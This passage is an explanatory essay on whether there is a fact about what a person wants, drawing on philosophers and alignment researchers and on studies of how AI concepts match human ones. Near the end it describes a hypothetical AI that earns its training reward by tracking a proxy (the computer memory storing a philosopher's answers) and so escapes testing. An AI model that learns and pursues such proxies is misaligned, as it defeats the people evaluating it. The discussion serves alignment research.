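An obvious test is to tell her the true risk and see what she does. If she switches to the train, that seems to favour reading A, but a defender of reading B can say that the conversation about death upset her, just as the salesman did. If she keeps driving, a defender of reading A can say that she did not grasp the number, as one would expect of someone with no feel for statistics. Further evidence, such as how she treats ladders and smoke alarms, may make one of these explanations less plausible, but only to someone who already has a view about which mistakes people tend to make. Steiner's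 reply about evolution applies to that view too. A later section explains a theorem about inferring goals from behaviour which shows that this difficulty is general.

Steiner adds that he deliberately does things, such as moving to a new city and making new friends, that in some sense make him a different person. So even with a goal as simple-sounding as survival, an interpreter has to decide what counts as survival before asking how much a person wants it. If Nadia wants the human being called Nadia to go on living, moving to a new city doesn't threaten that goal, but if she wants there to be someone in ten years who cares about what she cares about now, it does, and she moves knowing this.

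### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before anyone applied it to AI. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "temporary stage of a rabbit" would fit the occasion equally well. The linguist can ask further questions, but to understand the answers he has to translate other words, and he can adjust those translations to fit any of the three readings. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other.

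Quine advised translators choosing a manual to suspect any translation on which the speakers deny something obvious, and otherwise to prefer what is simple and makes conversation go smoothly. He regarded this as practical advice. Two linguists could both follow it well and still disagree, and there would be no fact about which of them was right.

Donald Davidson, who helped devise the money-pump argument, gave the same advice a larger role in his 1973 article "Radical Interpretation". His *principle of charity* is that the interpreter should read the stranger as mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. Davidson thought this was unavoidable, because if someone's noises and movements made no sense by our standards, we would have no reason to think they expressed beliefs or wants at all. An interpreter who finds that Nadia's preferences are circular should first suspect that he has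 misunderstood her.

Davidson accepted that several interpretations might satisfy the principle, and he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Someone who says it is 68 degrees Fahrenheit agrees with someone who says it is 20 degrees Celsius. The comparison works when one interpretation can be converted into the other without loss, but it does not work for readings A and B. The train is better for Nadia than the car on only one of those readings, while the warmer of two days is the same on both temperature scales.

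David Lewis replied to Davidson in a 1974 article with the same title. Lewis begins by supposing that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asks how we could work out from this his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words (quoted in Chalmers, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lewis's interpreter could use facts about the inside of Karl's head as well as his behaviour, which was all that Davidson's interpreter had.

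Lewis also had a principle of charity, under which Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would have if we had lived his life. He combined it with a *rationalisation principle*, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The principle of charity gives us a reason, missing in the previous section, to reject the reading on which Nadia wants to die and brakes at red lights by mistake, because someone with her upbringing and experiences would be very unlikely to want to die. But either reading A or reading B could be true of someone with her history.

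Lewis did not expect such ties to last. If someone showed that all the known principles allowed two perfect solutions for Karl, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and gave no proof. It also concerns perfect solutions, and none of the readings of Nadia considered here is perfect. Reading A breaks the rationalisation principle when she drives, and reading B breaks it when she buys the car. A further principle might settle which breach is worse, but it would need some support beyond the fact that it ends the tie.

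Daniel Dennett based his account on prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and having them requires nothing more.

Dennett's essay "True Believers" (1981) also uses a thermostat as an example. A bare thermostat could control the water level in a tank if someone changed what it was connected to, so little about the device itself determines what its states represent. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes to see whether the people in the room are shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel and insulation. Each addition leaves fewer places where someone could install it without redesigning it. A person has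 far more connections to the world than even the improved thermostat. For example, someone who cared about a warm house would go upstairs and unblock the vents.

This seems to be the best answer to Steiner's comparison in the older literature. It gives good reason to think that Nadia fears crashes themselves and not something that merely goes along with them. But it does much less to settle how heavily she should weigh that fear against half an hour at home, and readings A and B differ about that.

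In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real when there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose an observer records whether Nadia takes the car or the train on 250 working days. A plain list takes 250 bits, one for each day. A simple account of her wants takes 40 bits to state and gets 20 days wrong. Specifying the day of each exception takes about 8 bits, so the whole description takes 40 + 20 × 8 = 200 bits. A more complicated account takes 160 bits to state and gets only 5 days wrong, so its whole description also takes 160 + 5 × 8 = 200 bits.

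Both accounts are shorter than the list, so both describe real patterns by Dennett's test. They may still differ on what Nadia will do tomorrow, or on which days were lapses. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could differ in this way and that no deeper fact would show one of them to be right.

According to Chalmers, programmes that rely only on behaviour, including those of Quine, Davidson and Dennett, have gradually gone out of favour, and theorists now look for principles that connect a system's inner workings with what it believes and wants. Many of these principles concern *information* (what an inner state reliably correlates with) or *use* (what the state causes). One classic principle of use says that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

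Chalmers reports that use-based theories "often leave many indeterminacies", and that theorists increasingly combine them with information-based ones. The combination should help most with perception, where a group of brain cells may respond to edges at a particular angle and to little else. It is harder to see what an overall want would correlate with. Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete theory, and that it is not obvious whether one is possible.

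Chalmers attributes more to thermostats than Steiner does. He thinks it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Steiner could accept this way of talking and ask whether Chalmers means the temperature of the sensor or of the room.

### Wants made up on the spot

So far both sides have assumed that there is a stable person to interpret. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater questions this in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), which begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about whether Anna wanted to die when she threw herself under a train, but there is no fact about this, just as there is none about Harry Potter's blood type. Chater then imagines a real Anna who survives and explains herself in hospital. He thinks her explanation would be one more interpretation,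 made up when someone asked. In his view, the mind improvises beliefs and motives as needed, and has no hidden store of them for a person to report accurately or inaccurately. The improvisations resemble one another because each draws on memories of earlier ones.

If Chater is right, an AI that asks Nadia whether she wants to move may help create the want she then reports, and she had no earlier want to misreport. The best evidence for his view comes from experiments in which people fluently explain choices they never made.

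But even if Nadia improvises her answer, there can still be a fact about what she would say. If she would say that she doesn't want to go to prison no matter when or how anyone asked, then she has a stable disposition, and there seems to be no harm in calling it a want. Chater's argument is stronger where her answers would vary with her mood or the wording of the question, as they might about the move.

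### How much the view denies

People who say there is no fact about what someone wants may mean different things. The strongest claim is that there are no facts about wants at all. Quine came close to this view. His strict account of what the world contains would have included people's bodies and behaviour but not their beliefs and desires, though he didn't object to mentioning these in daily life. Chater denies that people have hidden, lasting motives, but he accepts that they have thoughts and feelings from moment to moment.

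A more moderate claim is that there are facts about many of a person's wants but not about what the person wants overall. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend something like this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of finding them already formed. It may be a fact that Nadia values both safety and old friends, even if there is no rate at which she would exchange one for the other. Davidson's view also belongs here, if the facts about her wants are whatever all acceptable interpretations have in common. So does Dennett's, since on his view a want that every good predictive account includes is as real as a want can be. Lewis is closer to the realists, because he expected the right principles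 to leave a single answer wherever a perfect one existed.

Steiner holds that there are facts about what a person wants only relative to a way of interpreting her. Similarly, a passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and neither speed is more real than the other. An observer who chooses a way of modelling Nadia can find out from the evidence what she wants according to that model, but no model is more correct than the others. Steiner does not deny that people want things in the ordinary sense.

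In *Goodhart*, Steiner says that different accounts of a person need not be combined by giving each a probability, because they can all be acceptable models of the same physical system. An AI that thought one of the two readings was true might give reading A a probability of 0.6 and reading B 0.4, then look for evidence to improve its estimate. On Steiner's view, the AI would have no uncertainty about which reading is true, but it would need a policy for cases in which acceptable models disagree.

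Many people will feel that they discover facts about their own wants. But whether someone thinks of her values as something to discover is a separate question from whether there is anything to discover, as a participant in the discussion of *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* pointed out.

### What an AI could aim at instead

If nothing determines a single overall want, an AI needs another target. Steiner proposes that it learn how people want to be interpreted. Most of us have such preferences. A smoker who is trying to quit would like others to treat his craving as an addiction and his resolution as what he wants. Nadia might want an AI to regard her driving as a considered choice, or to give little weight to anything she says late at night.

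An AI following this approach would start with some way of modelling Nadia and use it to work out what she wants, including how she wants to be modelled. It would then revise the model and repeat. In *Goodhart*, Steiner counts it as bad behaviour for an AI to model people in ways they would disapprove of, or to resolve conflicts between models in ways they would dislike. He thinks it is acceptable for people to have no deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about them in a particular way. He does not claim to know how to build such an AI. The problems he leaves unsolved include how to elicit these preferences and how simple the AI's starting point could be.

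Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, set out a more constructive plan in a 2019 research agenda. It starts from *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons that people make in their own heads, such as Nadia's thought that a safer commute would be better, other things being equal. The AI collects these, weights them, and combines them into a utility function, using the person's preferences about her own preferences as a guide. Armstrong aimed for a result good enough to act on and did not claim that it would be her one true utility function.

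Combining a person's wants into one ranking requires choices that can change the result. Suppose Nadia gives safety twice the weight of time. On safety the train scores 1 and the car 0.9, and on time the train scores 0 and the car 1. The train's total is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 and the car's is 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, so the car wins. But suppose the AI first stretches each scale so that the worse option scores 0 and the better one 1. The car's safety score falls to 0 and its total to 1, while the train's total is still 2, so the train wins. Both methods use the same comparisons and the same weights. Nadia may have a view about which is fairer, but it would be surprising if she had one about every such choice.

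Steiner acknowledges that many of his ideas were Armstrong's first. In the discussion of *Goodhart*, he says he is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new methods that could learn the whole structure of such models. He also notes that he avoided the word "utility" throughout his series. A commenter there suggested that Armstrong thinks the end result has to be a utility function because agents that maximise one, unlike other systems, remain stable when they reflect on their aims.

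Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences depend on context and change over time, so it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person's preferences when those preferences change or conflict. They would instead align AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A system with a narrow task should follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

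A good human travel agent does not need to know whether Nadia values her life at 10,000 units or 100,000. He finds out where she is going and when, tells her about the train, mentions the accident figures if she asks, and books what she chooses. Under the proposal, an assistant still has to understand her wants, since one who often misjudged them would be a bad assistant. But he needs to know much less about them, and when they are unsettled, he should usually ask her. The proposal would be less help to an AI redesigning Nadia's city, because no established role has standards that cover that job.

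AI companies' stated aims are closer to this proposal than to satisfying an overall want. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate request, the goals behind it and her unstated standards, and also to respect her right to make her own decisions and care about her long-term well-being. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, OpenAI ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and asks the model to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

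These documents combine several of the targets that Gabriel distinguished. One part of Anthropic's constitution uses idealised preferences, since it allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The question of how to idealise a person therefore still arises, but for a smaller range of decisions. A company's description of its aims is not evidence that its models achieve them.

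### The realist's reply

Someone who believes there is a fact about what Nadia wants can reply to Steiner that her preferences about how an AI should interpret her are wants too, so the AI has to interpret those as well. Suppose she says, "Don't treat my driving as a mistake." If the AI starts from reading A, it may put this down to the same blindness to risk that makes her drive, discount what she said, and stay with A. If it starts from reading B, it will take her at her word and stay with B. In both cases, the AI has consulted her about how to interpret her and taken her answer as confirming what it already assumed.

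The realist can then present Steiner with a dilemma. If there is a fact about what Nadia meant and how firmly she meant it, then there are facts about at least some of her wants. If there is no such fact, then the AI's designers made the decision for her when they chose its starting point.

Steiner sees the circularity and accepts it. In the discussion of *Humans aren't agents*, he says that when he calls an outcome bad, he means bad according to what he ordinarily wants, given how he is modelling himself at that moment. He does not think he needs a deeper kind of wanting to justify this. He challenges realists who favour a procedure for detecting true values to say how it models people and why that way is good, and then to compare it with some reasonable alternatives. The ideal advisors of the previous section do badly on this test, because there is more than one reasonable way to idealise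 Nadia.

The circularity matters more if different starting points often lead to different results. If nearly every sensible starting point led an AI to the same view of how Nadia wants to be interpreted, the designers' choice of starting point would hardly matter, and a realist could say that the common result was the fact all along. If starting points often led to different results, as they do in the example of her driving, the designers would be deciding part of what she wants. Nadia might then reasonably want to know who the designers were, although Steiner could accept their having this influence.

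## Why a capable AI might model human wants well even if it thinks in other concepts

Steiner denies that there is one true account of what Nadia wants, but he accepts that a smart AI could talk with her and predict what she does. Some of his opponents think such an AI would understand her wants at least as well as other people do, even if none of its concepts matched the human idea of wanting. They argue that it could translate into our concepts when it had to, and that it would have to keep track of what people pursue to predict them well. If Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions is right, many of the AI's concepts might be the same as ours.

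### Translating into human concepts

In the 2024 discussion of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky, the commenter ozziegooen argued that an AI could translate between its own concepts and human ones. Suppose an AI models the world in concepts that no human has, and Nadia asks it to find a commute she would accept. It may have no concept of a commute or of acceptance, but if it can hold a conversation with her, it can answer questions such as "Would Nadia call this a commute?" and "Would she accept it?" It can then check every plan it considers against these questions and discard those that fail. Similarly, a physicist can solve a school problem about a sliding block in Newton's terms, although she knows that relativity and quantum mechanics are more accurate.

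An AI whose concepts were much more complex than people's wouldn't necessarily struggle to understand people, even though they might well struggle to understand it. The claim that it would struggle is the one ozziegooen found most doubtful. A father usually knows why his six-year-old is crying, even if she has no idea what he does at the tax office.

Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asked why the AI would use human concepts at all. If it could simulate Nadia down to her quantum fields, it could work out which sounds from its loudspeaker would lead to which results without considering what the sounds meant. Similarly, exam tutors tell students to guess which answer the grader will mark correct, and not to take the question too literally. The reply was that the difference between predicting Nadia this way and understanding her may not matter, because if the AI always acts as it would if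 it understood her, it will find her the same commute. Wentworth said his own best guess did not conflict with this.

The grader in the exam example can be wrong, and then the answer she will mark correct is not the correct answer. Similarly, if Nadia has misunderstood a plan, what she would say about it may differ from what she wants. The AI could use its model to predict what she would say if she understood the plan. But then someone has to specify what she would learn and in what order, and the order can change her answer, as in the example of her aunt and her old friend.

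An AI that translated perfectly between its concepts and ours would therefore inherit the gaps in the human concept of an overall want. Suppose Nadia's friends knew everything about her and still disagreed about whether she wants to move. The AI could report their disagreement accurately but could not settle it. It would do better than her friends on questions where they share a concept but lack facts, such as how crowded the train is at eight in the morning. The argument also assumes that there is somebody whose answers the AI can predict, an assumption challenged in the next section.

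### Predicting what people do

Another participant in the discussion expected an AI to represent human values just to forecast the world, because much of what happens depends on what people do, and their actions are easier to predict if the AI assumes they pursue goals.

Suppose a forecaster has a list of 20 ways Nadia might spend a Saturday and has to predict which of any two she would choose. It could store her choice for each of the 190 pairs. If her preferences are complete and transitive, it can instead store 20 scores, one for each plan. If the scores depend only on cost, travel time and how many of her friends will be there, it needs only three weights, and it can also predict how she would react to a plan that isn't on the list. The forecaster saves less storage when her choices are less orderly, because it has to store every exception separately.

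Someone objected that people often pursue things very different from the values they proclaim. The reply was that a good forecaster would represent the proclaimed values too, because people use them to understand themselves. If Nadia says fitness matters to her, joins a gym in January and stops going in March, her words would have helped a forecaster predict that she would join, and her past behaviour would have helped predict that she would stop.

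The participant who made the original argument also expected, with less confidence, that an AI would represent what people would value after more reflection. People revise their values in partly orderly ways. When Nadia tries to explain an ideal she can't quite put into words, a forecaster can predict her next sentence more easily if it has worked out what she is getting at. A commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier if you know the correct answer or, if there isn't a single one, the range of valid answers.

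That qualification matters for Nadia's move, because her view may depend on which of two conversations comes first. If it does, a good forecaster would represent both possible outcomes and try to learn whom she is meeting for lunch. It wouldn't need a single variable for what she wants overall. So the argument gives good reason to expect a capable AI to represent what Nadia does, what she says and what she might come to endorse (her revealed, stated and idealised preferences). An AI that knew all of these would know her better than her colleagues do. But prediction alone gives it no reason to treat one of these preferences as what she wants overall when they conflict.

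### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that different minds will arrive at the same concepts. Quine's work gives a reason to doubt this, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with different internal structures. Babies, though, learn what a word means from a handful of examples. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 32 candidate meanings, while there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to divide 100 objects into those the word covers and those it doesn't. A baby must therefore have ruled out nearly all the candidates before hearing the word.

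Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be certain that its concept also appears in another mind's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent uses a *latent variable*, a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly, to explain what the parts have in common. Alice's latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

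The first condition is *mediation*. Once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ gives her no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). The second is *redundancy*, which means that she can work out Λ from either part alone. In the exact case, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In realistic cases, she remains slightly uncertain about Λ after observing either part.

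One example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, where X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees about 700 heads in the first batch will expect about 700 in the second, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The bias therefore satisfies mediation. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because anyone can estimate it from either batch with a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 0.014. With batches of ten flips, the typical error would be about 0.14, and redundancy would fail badly.

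Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent variable is natural, it can be computed from any latent variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain Alice's variable, so it is part of what they have in common. Mediation means that Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain Alice's. Bob might describe the coin by the logarithm of its odds, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and never think about probabilities, but Alice's 0.7 can still be calculated from his 0.85.

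They also proved that no weaker condition on Alice's variable guarantees translation. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because someone who already knows X₁ has nothing more to learn from it about X₂. For translation to work in that case, Alice's variable must be recoverable from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be recoverable from X₂ alone.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one example, a woman notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each of two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. If every bias was initially equally likely, seeing one batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, down from 1 bit before she saw either. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

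In a container of gas that has settled down, a thermometer gives the same reading in any small region. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one region barely helps you predict how they move in another. So an alien physicist who could predict the gas would have information from which we could calculate its temperature.

These results also support a version of the argument from prediction. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that a system with limited capacity will often represent natural latents when it tries to predict one part of the world from another.

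The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but a superintelligent AI would presumably make better predictions than people. One participant in the 2024 discussion rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis for this reason, arguing that an AI would need different concepts to make much smaller errors than humans. This participant still expected the AI to understand people well. However, Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts in question. Relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but it had to agree with Newton's predictions where they were accurate. Similarly, an AI's better theory of people should preserve the idea of wanting where that idea predicts well. People are very good at predicting that Nadia will not choose to go to prison, but much worse at predicting whether she will move.

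### Whether a person's wants meet the two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. To see whether Nadia's overall want is one, let X₁ be everything she says and does this year and X₂ everything she says and does next year.

Nadia's overall want fails the mediation condition. Someone who knew exactly what she wants could still learn a lot about her behaviour next year from her behaviour this year, which also reflects her habits, her accent, what she believes about road accidents and how badly she judges small risks. To satisfy mediation, the variable has to include every lasting fact about her that affects her behaviour. This larger bundle is a more promising candidate for a natural latent. When part of a system persists while the rest is thoroughly reshuffled, Wentworth and Lorell expect the persistent part to be approximately a natural latent between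 the earlier and later states. An AI that predicted Nadia as well as her sister does would then have the bundle in some form.

But the bundle doesn't show which parts are wants and which are mistakes. Two interpreters could make the same predictions about Nadia even if one used reading A, on which her driving is careless, and the other used reading B, on which it is sensible. Each could work out from its own model which number the other would assign to her death, so they would understand each other and still disagree about whether her driving is a mistake.

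The evidence for some of Nadia's wants is redundant, since almost any month of her life shows that she dislikes pain and likes company. Other wants, such as how much she would give up to look after a dying parent, appear only in unusual circumstances, and perhaps nothing she has done shows whether she would like to live for 500 years. Similarly, an AI could be confident about what people in general want, because any large library or town provides plenty of evidence that they fear pain and want friends. It would have less evidence about the wants that are peculiar to Nadia.

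*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test in which a person compares many pairs of options that involve her values, and researchers measure how well her answers so far predict the next one. If about ten numbers could summarise her values, the predictions should improve quickly and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons. Many different stretches of her life could then each contain enough evidence to recover those numbers. If the predictions were still improving steadily after thousands of comparisons, no ordinary stretch would contain enough evidence.

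Steiner raises a different objection, that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more learning algorithms single it out and if it is easier to locate in efficient models of the world. AI systems should then tend to use the most natural version of each concept.

This reply rules out some versions but may not single out the one we care about. What people approve of is probably an easier concept to learn than what they want overall, because people express approval directly in speech and writing. A system might learn that concept instead and still predict nearly everything people say about their wants.

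### How closely AI concepts match human ones

Researchers have compared concepts in different AI systems by looking at which things each system treats as similar. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, and similar items get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

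One of their main tests used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model. They then found the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, and counted how many neighbours matched. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. A wider network has more numbers that can be similar by accident, and a deeper one has more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained.

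They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in similarity with model size. For the test that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

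Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much we can infer even from the shared neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of one car may be another car in both models only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

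When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the average share of the ten nearest neighbours that matched fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, and the share stayed stable if they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. But two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing as the collection grew. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. The trend towards closer agreement in better language models also levelled off when they tested recent ones.

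*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) challenges the conclusion about neighbours for another reason. The earlier comparisons set a measure of which nearby items are related against measures of the numerical layout of the whole collection. These measures differ both in how much of the collection they cover and in what they measure about it, so either difference could explain why the results differed.

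None of these experiments compares a model with a person. The odd-one-out task, which *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes, is a common way to do that. People look at photographs of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object changes which features matter. For example, tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

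Researchers can give a model the same task by comparing its lists of numbers for the three objects, finding the two that are most alike, and treating the remaining object as its choice. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) scores models this way against 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 images. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and even a perfect model would miss some judgements because people disagree.

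Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such judgements from language models, some of which could also process images. They found that 66 interpretable dimensions captured the judgements well, and that the models grouped objects much as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models formed broad categories similar to human ones but were poor at reproducing which members of a category people consider typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

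So the match is closest for broad categories, both between models and between models and people. If the same is true of wants, an AI would easily learn that Nadia dreads prison but might divide up her reasons for driving quite differently than she does. This extrapolates from pictures, captions and household objects to wants. Wants may be harder to learn, because people disagree about them more than about categories such as birds.

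Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), studied values more directly by having AI agents learn how people judge various actions. The agents used measures of how similar the actions are, taken from different language models. When these measures were closer to people's own judgments of similarity, the agents generalised better and explored more safely while they learned. This gives some reason to think that an AI's concepts do matter, because they affect how much evidence it needs, at least in small systems with limited data. A superintelligent AI might make up for having concepts unlike ours by using more evidence, except about wants for which there is little evidence.

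### What language models already know about human values

Yudkowsky illustrated the complexity of human wishes with a story about a genie. A man asks it to get his mother away from the middle of a burning building, and the genie throws her out, because he didn't say he wanted her unhurt. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for years that it would be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, because people value so many things.

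In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look easier. GPT-4 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. When asked whether an outcome was good, it usually gave a sensible answer in plain words, and Barnett thought it was probably on its way to being "about as good as humans" at this. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that people at MIRI had ever expected advanced AIs not to understand them.

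Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people will approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions helps only as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Nate Soares of MIRI recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any other kind.

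A critic added that you can also find out what is good by phoning a stranger, and that nobody thinks this solves any part of alignment. Others answered that the stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

The two sides disagree about what an AI would do, but both expect a capable AI to know what people value. How much they agree on depends on what "human values" means, as another commenter noticed. The phrase can mean what people say when asked, or what they would conclude after the kind of idealisation Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-4 could give the answers people would give when asked about as well as a random adult could. Barnett compared it with an average person's judgement of what is good, so his evidence doesn't show that an AI could know what Nadia wants overall better than her sister does.

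In 2025 Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, gave a reason to expect current AI systems to have concepts like ours. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman motives. Carlsmith argued that developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early on what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness". Natural selection, by contrast, could not have produced people motivated by the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that idea.

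Carlsmith added that researchers who look inside these systems often find representations that people can recognise, but he warned of strong selection effects in this evidence. Researchers are more likely to notice concepts they already have. *Asking without Telling* (2020) used a method that reduces this problem by letting categories emerge from a model before comparing them with human ones. It found a category for people in ELMo and one for dates in BERT, two early language models. The method can miss categories, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

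Soares agreed that humanity is not completely foreign to language models, which removes one possible reason for pessimism. Carlsmith conceded that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. He also said that some records of recent models' reasoning gave him the impression of a strange, alien mind, and that he expects some of this strangeness to persist or grow in more powerful systems.

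He thinks a system can be reliable enough without matching human concepts everywhere. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but people can still use the classifiers successfully, even on pictures unlike those in their training data. He expected Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that the generalisation that matters most differs in important ways from what we have seen so far. For example, a model might apply the word "accept" exactly as Nadia would in every case anyone has checked, but differently to a choice no human has ever faced.

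## How an AI's model of human wants could fail

A model might misapply a word in a new case because it has learned something that merely accompanied what Nadia meant by the word. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and the discussion below it, Wentworth and others worked out how this could happen to an AI whose concepts were nothing like ours.

### A world made of quantum fields

Physicists describe particles as ripples in quantum fields, which fill all of space. Wentworth imagines an AI that models everything in these terms. Its model represents Nadia as a complicated pattern of ripples, so it can predict what she will do and say, but it never reasons about people, trains or wanting. Wentworth does not expect a strong AI to work like this, but he uses the example to show that a system could be highly capable, and deal successfully with people, without using human concepts.

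The difficulty comes when Nadia gives the AI a goal, such as "Find me a commute I would accept." The AI pursues the goal as expressed in its own terms, so something has to determine which patterns of ripples count as Nadia, as a commute and as acceptance. The pattern for Nadia must still include her after a haircut or in ten years, but not a recording of her voice.

In the most extreme version, no faithful translation would fit inside the AI. Wentworth thinks the more realistic danger is that a translation exists but is very long, so whoever gives the AI its goal must get many details right. Suppose each detail has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. With ten details, the chance that all are right is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 99%. With 10,000 details, it is about 1 in 22,000. Some of the errors would be harmless, but nobody would know which. Wentworth gives about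 a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts will be this alien where it matters.

### The philosopher who leaves the room

Ozziegooen answered that the AI could find out what people mean by predicting what they would say. Another participant agreed that this works while there is somebody to predict, and asked what happens when there no longer is.

Suppose researchers want the AI to judge moral questions as a certain wise philosopher would. They cannot look inside the AI and pick out its representation of the philosopher, because they would see only numbers describing physical fields. So they reward the AI whenever its answer matches his. The AI could earn the full reward by predicting the philosopher's conclusion, the sound waves where he sits, or the state of the computer memory that stores his answers, because these always agree during training.

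The researchers then put the AI to work. The philosopher goes home, and somebody reuses the memory to store holiday photos. If the AI learned the rule about the memory, it still predicts the memory's contents perfectly, but its answers no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy. The participant called this "malgeneralization" because the AI has generalised without error from what it learned, but not in the way anyone wanted.

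Testing the AI on fresh questions before releasing it would not help, because the researchers would need the philosopher to mark the answers, and the rules agree whenever he is there to mark them. Only his judgements on cases he never considers could distinguish between the rules, and he never makes those judgements.

The participant's opponent in the exchange thought somebody could always be present, but nobody can watch everything a widely used system does, and some of its work would be too complicated for a watcher to judge. The opponent also argued that an AI trained on vast amounts of English would need a reliable translation between its own concepts and English, and that a preference for simple models would push its concepts towards those of English speakers. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, Del Rivo (2024) considers a stronger version of this argument, that learning a human language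 already means acquiring the concepts it expresses, and thinks this is partly correct.

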